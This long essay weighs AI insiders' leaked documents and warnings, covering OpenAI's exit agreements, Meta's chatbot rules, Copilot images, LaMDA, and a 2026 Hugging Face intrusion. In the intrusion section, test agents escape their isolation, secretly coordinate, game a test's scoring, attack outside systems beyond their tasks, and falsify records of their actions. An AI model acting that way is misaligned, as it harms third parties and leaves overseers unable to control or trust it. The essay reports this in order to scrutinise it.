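The reporter then takes the document to the company. If the company confirms it, the question of authenticity is more or less settled. The reporter learns very little from a "no comment". A flat denial deserves slightly more weight than the denial of a rumour, because the company doesn't know how many other copies exist and would look terrible if one surfaced. A regulator is in a stronger position because it can often order the company to produce its own copy and the emails about it.

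### How a genuine document can mislead

Whoever leaks a document also chooses what to leave out. One slide in Haugen's archive reported that 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook did not dispute the figure but objected that the slide covered 12 problems, and that on the other 11, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Both sides described the slide correctly, but the girls' answers could not show what Instagram did to them, because the researchers had only asked for their opinions.

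Meta, formerly Facebook, raised a similar objection in November 2025. Horwitz, by then at Reuters, had obtained documents in which the company projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue would come from advertising for scams and banned goods. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the story. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the documents "a selective view" and said the estimate was too high because it included many legitimate ads. He said the company had later arrived at a lower figure, but he declined to provide it. Missing context is a fair complaint, but a much less persuasive one when the company withholds that context.

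A document's status can also be unclear. A draft may contain a proposal that nobody adopted, and a forecast can look like a rule. One Meta document stated that the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15 per cent of revenue. Stone said the number came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. The manager in charge had written, "We have specific revenue guardrails," which favours Reuters' reading, but someone with only the number could not have known whether it was a limit or a projection. A document also does not show who read it. Meta's staff prepared briefing notes on scam ads for Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, but Reuters could not find out whether he ever saw them.

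Companies also use documents selectively. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (January 2026) accused Elon Musk, who was suing the company, of cherry-picking from the private journal of its president, Greg Brockman. According to OpenAI, Musk's court filing also said he had wanted OpenAI to stay "essentially philanthropic", whereas in a longer excerpt of his 2017 remarks he discussed changing it to an ordinary kind of company. But OpenAI chose that excerpt, and the best way to check for selective quotation is to read the whole document and those written just before and after it. Outsiders can seldom do this unless a court makes the documents public.

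### The OpenAI exit papers

Before May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a release of legal claims, along with an NDA and a non-disparagement agreement. Piper (2024) reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that the terms forbade people to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or to acknowledge that the NDA existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

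The NDA stayed secret partly because most people signed it and it barred them from mentioning it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, refused to sign, and confirmed this on 11 May in a comment on the online forum LessWrong. News outlets put the equity at stake at $1.7 million to $2 million, which AIWI reports was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so he was not free to reveal everything he knew.

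Piper's first story appeared on 17 May. She had seen the agreement, and OpenAI did not deny that it was real. A spokesperson replied that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

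The next day, chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI's old exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", that the company had never used it, and that he was embarrassed. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

#### What Vox published

On 22 May, Vox followed with a second story based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, and reproduced the most important ones. They included:

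- A termination letter telling people with vested units (OpenAI's version of shares) to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, had signed it.
- The NDA, which offered people nothing in return except equity they had already earned. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed it.
- The incorporation papers of the company that handled staff equity. These let OpenAI reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, and gave it complete discretion over who could sell shares in a tender offer. All three signatures on the page were Altman's, dated 10 April 2023.

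The leaked emails showed how OpenAI used these terms. In two cases, the exit papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to review them, and a representative repeated the deadline. When a second asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity". After a former employee refused the first agreement and found a lawyer, OpenAI threatened to exclude him from future tender offers unless he signed.

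The tender-offer threat makes Altman's statement less reassuring. OpenAI could truthfully say it had never taken back anyone's shares while telling a former employee that he might never be able to sell them. When Vox asked about this, a spokesperson said former employees had been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", which leaves open whether they had to sign first.

#### What the signatures showed

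Altman's signature proves that he formally approved papers giving OpenAI these powers, but not that he read the clauses or remembered them 13 months later. Chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have written for them. "This was happening" might also refer to the threats that staff made to people who were leaving, rather than to the clauses. AIWI says Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, were aware of the provisions, but Vox made the narrower point that the signatures "complicate" their claim not to have known. The documents support no more than that. Not having known is still an uncomfortable defence for a chief executive, because it means he signed papers giving the company sweeping powers over his employees' savings without noticing.

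The case against Kwon is stronger. He had signed a letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. In a message to staff leaked to Vox, he wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier. So some people at OpenAI knew about the problem around the time Kokotajlo left, weeks before the press reported it. It is unclear whether the emails pressing people to sign were sent before or after the team caught it.

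Messages between Altman and the lawyers who drafted the incorporation papers would be the best evidence of what he knew. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the papers without his knowledge. Kwon apologized in response but did not directly answer the question.

#### The reversal

OpenAI backed down within a week of the first story. On 22 May it told current staff that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. On 23 May it wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it released most of them from their promises not to criticise the company, except where the agreement bound both sides. Vox noted that OpenAI had still not promised to let people sell their shares regardless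 of what they signed or said.

Many accounts say that Kokotajlo gave up his equity, while OpenAI insists that it never took anyone's. The 60-day rule for signing probably explains how both can be true. If he left in April, he could still sign on 23 May, so OpenAI had not yet had to decide whether to take the equity he had accepted losing. Piper later said that the company contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of her first article.

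His refusal started the story, but the documents probably did more to force the reversal. OpenAI could have answered his comment alone by saying that he had misread a complicated contract, but that defence no longer worked once Vox had printed a sentence from the documents with an executive's signature below it. Pressure from employees, who had been raising concerns about the restrictions after the first article, also contributed.

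### Meta's chatbot guidelines

Horwitz's report on Meta's chatbot rules, published on 14 August 2025, was based on a single internal document of more than 200 pages. Global News carries the Reuters article under the title *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. One rule allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, so the argument was about what it meant. Stone said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and the company removed them after Reuters asked about them.

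The rules in Meta's chatbot document are hard to explain as a simple error. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the chief ethicist. The rules allowed a chatbot to praise a child's looks but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable, a distinction somebody must have thought about. In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), Horwitz said that this was an operational document for the staff and contractors who trained the models, not a loose idea of what the rules might be.

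Horwitz also reported Meta's position that its senior policy staff had never really intended to authorise such conversations. That may be true, since approvers can easily miss a page in a document that long. Altman made much the same defence. Another Meta spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, later went further than Stone and admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025).

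Only Meta's chat logs could show how often its chatbots had talked to children this way. The guidelines listed answers that trainers should accept, with a warning that these were not necessarily ideal, and did not record real conversations. Evidence of how the chatbots behaved came from other sources, including earlier Wall Street Journal reporting that they engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers.

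Politicians acted without waiting for the logs. PPC Land's *Meta faces investigation over AI bots talking to kids inappropriately* reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the day after the Reuters story and demanded more of the company's records. In a letter, Senator Markey's office complained that Meta had not revised the rules until Reuters made them public. Reuters had reported that Meta cut the passages earlier, in response to its questions, so the letter's small error made Meta look slower to act than it was.

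### Shane Jones and the image generator

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, did not need internal documents to support his main claim, because anyone who could use Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image generator, could test the claim by entering a prompt. On 6 March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board about the tool, which used a version of OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. Jones said that the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a picture with a sexually objectified woman in it (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*).

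CNBC replicated Jones's results, according to GZERO Media's *Troubling images plague Microsoft's Copilot*. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator* describes an editor's own test with different prompts, in which the words "Jewish boss" produced antisemitic caricatures. That test supports Jones's general claim about weak safeguards more than it supports any of his particular examples. The two outlets disagree about his job. GZERO Media describes him as a "red-teamer", someone whose task is to make a system misbehave, while Tom's Hardware notes that he did not work on Microsoft's AI team. For most accusations this disagreement would matter a good deal, but here anyone who doubted his expertise could look at the pictures.

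An image generator gives a different picture each time a prompt is repeated, so one offensive picture shows that the tool can produce it, but not how often it does. If one picture in 20 from a certain prompt is objectionable, someone who makes ten pictures has about a 60 per cent chance (0.95^10) of seeing nothing wrong, and may honestly report that the complaint was false. A fair test would fix the prompt in advance and count every picture, including the harmless ones.

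The chance to repeat the test may also disappear quickly. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reported that by 8 March Microsoft had blocked some of the prompts, including "pro choice" and "four twenty", but that other problems, such as violent car crash scenes, remained. When Stuff tried the blocked prompts for *Microsoft censors Copilot AI prompts* (2024), it got an error message instead of pictures. Blocking them so soon after the complaint looks like a partial admission, although a company might also block a harmless prompt just to end the bad publicity. After the change, anyone checking how the product used to behave had to rely on saved pictures.

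Jones also argued that ChatGPT, which used OpenAI's image model with different safeguards, already prevented many of these images. Outsiders could check this claim by giving both products the same prompts. If he was right, Microsoft could have fixed much of the problem without waiting for a better model.

Prompts could not show how Microsoft had treated Jones's warnings. Jones said that he had spent three months trying to get the problem fixed, that the company had told him to take it to OpenAI, and that its lawyers had demanded he delete an open letter from LinkedIn. Microsoft said that it had recommended that he use its internal reporting channels and that it appreciated his work. The company's emails would be the obvious evidence to check. The public also cannot test models that a company has not released, which are often the ones that worry insiders most.

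### The LaMDA transcripts

Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, had plenty of documentation for his claim that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, meaning able to have feelings and experiences, but the documentation could not support the claim. In March 2022 he and a colleague held a series of conversations with LaMDA about whether it was sentient, and that June he went public with his belief that it was.

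The transcripts appear to have been genuine, and Lemoine was open about how he had edited them. In *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine (2022) explained that he had combined nine conversations from two days into the "interview", reordered some exchanges, and marked the questions he reworded. He left LaMDA's words unchanged, apart from joining some consecutive answers. He also linked to the full text and gave the hours at which the conversations should appear in Google's logs so that colleagues with access could check them, which is more than most leakers do to help others authenticate their material.

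None of that helps with the question of sentience. LaMDA had learned to imitate human conversation from human writing, and people often write about their feelings. It would probably have produced similar answers whether or not it felt anything, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Lemoine's questions also invited the answers he got. Near the start, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. Asking it in the same friendly way to explain why it was not sentient would have been a useful control.

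Some of the answers were also plainly false. One listed spending time with friends and family among the things LaMDA enjoyed, and Lemoine remarked during the conversation that it often described things it could not have done, such as being in a classroom. If LaMDA's checkable statements about its life are unreliable, there is little reason to trust its statements about its inner experience, which people can't check.

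Google reviewed and rejected Lemoine's claim, and also put him on leave. Fortune's *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (2022) quotes a spokesperson as saying there was "lots of evidence against it". Google told Business Insider that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that the company knew of nobody else who had made such sweeping claims. This is reasonable evidence that the transcripts were less compelling than Lemoine thought, though his colleagues had no better way to detect feelings than he did.

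Lemoine was more cautious in his document than his public reputation suggests. He left the question of sentience open and asked Google to investigate. His collaborator told LaMDA that nobody had a conclusive test for sentience, and without one, more transcripts would not have helped. Safety researchers can face a milder version of this problem. A log can accurately record a model writing that it wants to escape, but someone still has to find out whether the model would try.

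### The risk of taking papers

Taking documents makes an insider more credible but also easier to punish. Employment contracts usually forbid staff to remove confidential material, so an employer can dismiss a whistleblower for taking files even if the files prove the accusation. The employer may also sue for theft of trade secrets. US law gives some immunity to people who pass trade secrets to the government in confidence, but someone who posts them online cannot count on that protection.

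Some documents are much more dangerous to take than others. OpenAI had sent its exit letters to the people who were leaving, and it would be odd to call a threat against a former employee a trade secret. Even so, anyone who had signed the agreement risked losing their equity by showing it to a reporter. Haugen took a far greater risk by copying research from well beyond her own job. The riskiest document to take would be the design of an unreleased model, which is valuable to rivals and rarely needed to prove that a company skipped a safety test. Even Jones, whose main evidence was publicly available, had to take down his letter.

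For most insiders, the sensible first step is to talk to an independent lawyer before copying or forwarding anything, because the company's lawyers act for the company. It is safer to do this on a personal phone or computer, since an employer may be able to read what insiders write at work. AIWI points insiders to lawyers who give free advice, and suggests asking for help before there is a crisis.

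An insider can often preserve evidence without taking it by noting a record's title and date, where the company keeps it and who else has seen it, after checking with a lawyer that the note itself is safe to keep. A regulator or court with the right powers can then demand the record from the company, and a copy obtained this way needs less authentication. The company might destroy the record first, but that can be a crime, and a precise description makes the record's absence harder to explain. Such a note is not much use to a journalist, who cannot force the company to hand over the record, or in a country where no regulator is interested.

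If the lawyer agrees that keeping some papers is justified, a few the insider received in the normal course of work are easier to defend than an archive downloaded in their last week at the company. The insider should leave the originals unaltered and avoid opening files their job doesn't entitle them to see. They should also keep any pages that weaken their case, because the company has those pages too and will publish them if the insider doesn't.

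## Which earlier warnings were later borne out

Some insiders' claims that outsiders could not check at the time have become easier to judge. Former OpenAI executives have had to testify under oath, intruders have got into the company's systems, and its own AI agents have broken out of a test. It is fair to call a claim confirmed if the company has admitted its substance or good independent evidence supports it, and partly confirmed if that is true of only part of it. A claim is refuted if good evidence contradicts it, and otherwise stays open. The claim to judge is the one the insider made at the time, not a version improved afterwards.

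### The 2023 charge that Altman was not candid

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board gave no examples. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the findings of WilmerHale, a law firm that its new board had hired, but published only a summary. The firm concluded that the old directors had lost trust in Altman and had acted within their powers, but that his conduct had not required them to remove him.

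Much better evidence came out of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist in 2023 and himself a director, had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman on its first page of "a consistent pattern of lying". According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he thought the right response was to fire Altman. He sent the memo by a form of disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. (Three years later, OpenAI's leaders held disappearing messages against Korbak and Balesni.)

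The deposition also showed that Sutskever had checked little of the memo. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He had written that Altman was pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from another executive, whom Sutskever never asked. Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, said publicly in 2024 that it had not fired Altman. Sutskever also described the experiences of several other people without speaking to them, because "it didn't occur to me". When a lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of one episode, he said no, but that he had learned how important first-hand knowledge was.

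Murati's own testimony is stronger because she described what Altman had said to her. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviews models before release. Asked under oath whether he was telling the truth, she said no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, according to a copy of The Verge's report on techyes (2026). Sutskever's memo appears to describe the same episode, but his information came from her, so it does not independently corroborate her account. He did not know whether the model had eventually gone through the safety review.

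Both witnesses now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI, which gives them a reason to make Altman look bad. But Murati also testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify firing him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She called her criticism "completely management related". Someone trying to ruin Altman would be unlikely to say either of these things. CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* reports that Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI, which he put at about $7 billion. Anything he said that hurt the company could therefore also cost him money. A better reason to be cautious about his account is that he had wanted Altman gone for at least a year before the vote, and may have read ambiguous incidents in the worst light.

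This evidence is mainly about how Altman treated his executives, but the board's charge was about how he treated the board. Two of the directors who fired him testified about that. Helen Toner described a pattern of behaviour related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Tasha McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Futurism's *Sam Altman Faces Nightmare Questions in Cross-Examination*. Their willingness to repeat the charge under oath matters, but they cannot corroborate it because they made it in the first place. Shivon Zilis, another former director, gave a specific example, testifying that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT being released in 2022 without any communication with them.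 Zilis is hardly neutral, since she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but Toner had made a similar complaint in 2024.

Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that he also conceded there had surely been times in his life when he did not tell the truth. Most honest people would have to say the same, so the admission is very weak evidence of dishonesty.

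The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said during the trial that it came down to "who the jurors are going to believe", according to Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors instead found that Musk had sued too late. Their finding was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on the merits. Even a ruling on the merits would have decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, not whether Altman had misled his directors.

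The charge is partly confirmed. There is good sworn evidence that Altman told a senior executive something untrue about a safety review, and weaker evidence that he withheld information from the board. The most useful documents would be the messages between Altman and the directors.

Another insider story from the same week has held up much worse. On 22 November 2023 Reuters reported, from two anonymous sources, that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity, linked to a project called Q*, and that the letter was one of the reasons for Altman's dismissal. The Verge soon quoted a source who said the board had never received such a letter. Toner and Sutskever testified under oath that the reasons were Altman's honesty and management, and Sutskever had wanted him dismissed long before any letter. The claim that the letter contributed to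 the dismissal is best counted as refuted. The claim that the discovery could threaten humanity is harder to judge. OpenAI released a model based on the project in September 2024 without any disaster, but the warning had no time limit.

### Aschenbrenner's warning about security

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo warned of a danger that outsiders could later observe. He argued that OpenAI could not stop foreign actors from stealing its key algorithmic secrets or its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. In Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he says that he first showed the memo to a few colleagues and managers, most of whom found it helpful, and that a security incident a few weeks later led him to send it to board members.

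In July 2024, a New York Times article, reprinted in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), made public what was probably the same incident. Early in 2023, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its AI. Executives told the staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was a private individual with no known link to a foreign government. In response to the article, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company disagreed with many of Aschenbrenner's claims.

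This supports half of the warning. If a lone hacker could get in, a foreign intelligence service presumably could have too, but nobody has shown that one did. And the hacker took descriptions of the technology, not the model weights.

In July 2026, security researchers from the firm Hacktron provided more evidence when they got into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account with the help of Anthropic's Claude. They could then read files in OpenAI's private code repository and suggest changes to them. *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, reports that people familiar with the repository say it holds the company's algorithmic secrets, though probably not the weights. The researchers stopped once they realised what they could see, and told OpenAI. The company found only "limited reads" of private material. It also took a quarter of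 its production engineers off their projects to work on defence, and its president, Greg Brockman, said they "found a number of serious issues".

That is close to an admission that OpenAI's security was poor in 2026, but it is much weaker evidence about 2023. The Hacktron team failed with one version of Claude and succeeded within a day of getting a newer one, so they had tools that no attacker had when Aschenbrenner wrote his memo. A company can fall behind such tools without having been careless three years earlier. In 2026 a Saudi national was also arrested, accused of bugging meetings at OpenAI. If that person turns out to have been working for a government, the case would be closer to what Aschenbrenner feared. For now, the warning is partly confirmed. Outsiders have twice reached technical secrets, but the theft he feared most, by a foreign state, has not come to light.

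Aschenbrenner's claim about why he was dismissed in April 2024 is still unresolved. He says OpenAI told him that he was being fired, and not just warned, "because of the security memo", while the spokesperson said that his concerns "did not lead to his separation". The company's stated reason was a document he had shared with outside researchers. He says the sensitive part was a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, although OpenAI had already published a similar timetable. He was also one of the few employees who had not signed the letter demanding Altman's return, which is another possible motive but not evidence that the company acted on it. Even if he was right about security, OpenAI could have fired him for an unrelated reason. Notes from the meeting in which it fired him would probably show whose account is correct.

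### Balaji's argument about copyright

Suchir Balaji worked at OpenAI for nearly four years and helped collect the data the company used to train its models. In October 2024 he told the New York Times that training the models on copyrighted work broke the law, and he published an essay explaining why. He died in November 2024, and San Francisco's medical examiner ruled the death a suicide.

The dispute was about law, because people already knew roughly what OpenAI had done. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Balaji argued that none of the four favoured ChatGPT. He put most weight on the market effect, because a chatbot can replace the sources it learned from. For example, he cited research showing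 that visits to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell after ChatGPT came out. OpenAI answered that it trained on publicly available data, and that fair use and long-standing precedents protected this.

American trial judges reached different conclusions in 2025:

- In February, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected a fair-use defence from a company that had used a rival's legal summaries to train a search tool. He stressed that the tool was not generative AI, the kind that writes new text.
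- In June, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims.
- Two days after Alsup's ruling, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who had sued it brought almost no evidence of harm to their market. He added that in many cases such training would be unlawful, since a model can flood the market with competing work.

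Overall, Balaji's conclusion has lost support, because the two judges who considered language models both found their training lawful on the facts before them. His main argument, about harm to the market, has fared better. Chhabria took that harm as seriously as Balaji did, though Alsup dismissed it by comparing the models to schoolchildren who learn to write well. Neither case involved OpenAI. At the end of 2025, no federal appeals court had settled the question, and the New York Times' suit against OpenAI was still pending. The claim therefore remains open, and Balaji's experience inside the company adds little weight to it, since what he knew first-hand was mostly undisputed.

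### The Hugging Face intrusion

For years insiders had warned that AI companies might fail to contain or monitor their own models. The two OpenAI employees gave the most precise warning in their emails about the monitoring of model tests, and the company reportedly ignored the emails. Other evidence also appeared before July 2026. That May, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents had knowingly acted against their users' intentions, some by breaking out of test environments and some by hiding what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all supplied information for METR's report.

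#### Who disclosed what

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of hacking ability for which OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards. Hugging Face stopped them and announced a breach on 16 July (Willison (2026)). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and made a public statement on 21 July (Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*).

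In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. By the company's own dates, that discovery came three days after Hugging Face, the victim, had made the attack public. Koch and co-authors treat OpenAI's failure to disclose the attack before Hugging Face did as evidence against its honesty. But if OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible, it had nothing to disclose, though the late discovery would then reflect poorly on its monitoring.

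OpenAI had noticed part of the problem earlier. The agents used one internal service so heavily that it broke down, and OpenAI investigated and locked the service down without understanding what was happening, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI conceded in its August report that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

Other incidents took longer to become public. Koch and co-authors list attacks by agents on a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites, all of which became public in September. They say OpenAI kept at least one quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman said of the delays that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

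#### What METR found

OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research into its offices for six days over three visits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some also worked on falsifying records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts the team evaluated contained small falsifications.

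The investigation corrected one point in OpenAI's first account. In July, the company had said the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how it was scored.

OpenAI set the scope and could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators said that, apart from cuts they had noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. That is reassuring about the part they examined, but the whole incident lasted about two months. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* says OpenAI limited them to a single week. The report gives the permitted period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from the last week of it. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools, which Hjalmar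 Wijk described as "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. The team took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They also admitted that, while editing, they had thought about the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, which few official inspectors would have to worry about.

#### Which warnings it confirms

OpenAI has accepted that it missed signs it should have acted on, which confirms the two employees' warning. The more general warning that a frontier developer could lose control of agents during a test has also been confirmed, and Anthropic and Meta have reported smaller failures.

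The intrusion does not confirm that people will permanently lose control of AI. Hugging Face's staff stopped the agents with the help of ordinary open models, and OpenAI shut down the internal prototype that was mainly responsible. The agents were also pursuing a narrow goal. But Jacob Coxon argued at the New York hearing that more capable agents would be harder to stop, and The Korea Times quotes him there as expecting something similar to happen again with much more capable AIs. He resigned two months after the attack and did not predict it, though the attack may be a good reason to take his forecast seriously.

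### What the verdicts add up to

The table adds four claims from earlier cases to those above.

| Claim | When made | Company's answer at the time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LaMDA was sentient | 2022 | Google reviewed and rejected it | Open, as no test exists |
| OpenAI could not protect its secrets from foreign actors | 2023 | Disagreed with many of his claims | Partly confirmed |
| Altman was not candid with the board | 2023 | His conduct had not required his removal | Partly confirmed |
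| A letter about a dangerous discovery helped to bring Altman down | 2023 | A source denied that the board had received one | Refuted |
| Microsoft's image generator made violent and sexual pictures | 2024 | Pointed to its internal reporting channels | Confirmed |
| OpenAI's exit papers put vested equity at risk | 2024 | It had never cancelled any | Confirmed |
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval | 2024 | Microsoft denied it | Partly confirmed |
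| OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner over his security memo | 2024 | OpenAI denied it | Open |
| Training ChatGPT on copyrighted work was unlawful | 2024 | Fair use | Open |
| Nobody was properly monitoring OpenAI's newest models in testing | Before July 2026 | Reportedly ignored the warning | Confirmed |

Six of the ten warnings are at least partly confirmed and only one is refuted. But these are famous cases, and a warning often becomes famous because something later happened to support it, so they don't establish that AI insiders are usually right. Suppose insiders made 100 serious warnings and only 20 were correct. If reporters went back to 15 of those 20 but only 5 of the other 80, three-quarters of the well-known warnings would be correct. Nobody has a list of all the complaints that AI staff have made to their managers, so the true proportion is unknown. It could even be higher than in the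 table, because a company that fixes a problem leaves nothing for a newspaper to confirm, and some employees with good evidence never speak.

Vague warnings are also much easier to confirm than to refute. "Security is weak" looks right after any breach, and most large technology companies have a breach sooner or later. If 90 per cent of companies with poor security and 60 per cent of those with decent security would suffer a publicised breach within three years, a breach is only 1.5 times as likely at a company with poor security, so it is weak evidence that the warning was right. A warning that a company will one day lose control of its agents is harder still to refute, because a single incident could confirm it after any length of time without one. The image-generator claim was a better test because, had it been false, anyone could have shown that by typing in the prompts.

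It is also too early to judge some warnings. Devin Kim's allegations about Grok are only a few months old, and nobody can score Coxon's report that AI's builders think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade until the decade is over. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of a 50 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2027 is nearly due, but a single 50 per cent forecast cannot turn out badly wrong either way. To judge a forecaster, someone has to collect many of their dated predictions and check whether events they called 50 per cent likely happened about half the time.

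## Money, jobs and fame after going public

Outsiders may need years to find out whether a warning was right, and the whistleblower has to earn a living in the meantime. Some AI insiders have lost their jobs, and one went on to run a hedge fund that held tens of billions of dollars. Critics often treat money made later as proof that a whistleblower spoke to get rich. Whether that follows depends on when the person could have expected the money and what would happen to it if anyone acted on the warning.

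### Shares given up and shares kept

Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares were due to vest. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The size of his grant is not public, so it is hard to say how much money he gave up by leaving. Part of the grant was presumably pay for the four months he had already worked. The rest was for future work, and anyone who quits a job gives up that pay.

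His timing is better evidence of sincerity than the amount. Someone who mainly wanted money could have waited until early November, collected the first shares and then posted the same thread. Anthropic listed on the stock market later that month at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

Kokotajlo's sacrifice is easier to measure, because he had already earned the roughly $1.7 million of OpenAI equity that he put at risk. He may have lost nothing in the end, because OpenAI backed down a month later. But his refusal is as good a sign of sincerity as if OpenAI had taken every share, since he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. The stake looks far more valuable in hindsight, because OpenAI's valuation has risen from about $86 billion in early 2024 to a reported $1.25 trillion in November 2026, but he couldn't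 have counted on that rise when he refused.

Coxon kept his OpenAI shares and has not disclosed how many he has. On 9 November 2026 the political scientist Rob Reich asked him about them on stage at Stanford University, in an exchange that NDTV reported. Coxon agreed that the shares were "blood money" and that giving them up would let him take the moral high ground, but he said he kept them because "I like money, bro." He said he would donate the money if he thought it would change anything. When Reich persisted, Coxon suggested that Reich could stop asking, then conceded that this was a dodge.

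People on social media ridiculed the answer. The Standard reports that a few days later Coxon changed his mind and committed to donating the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, though he didn't name any.

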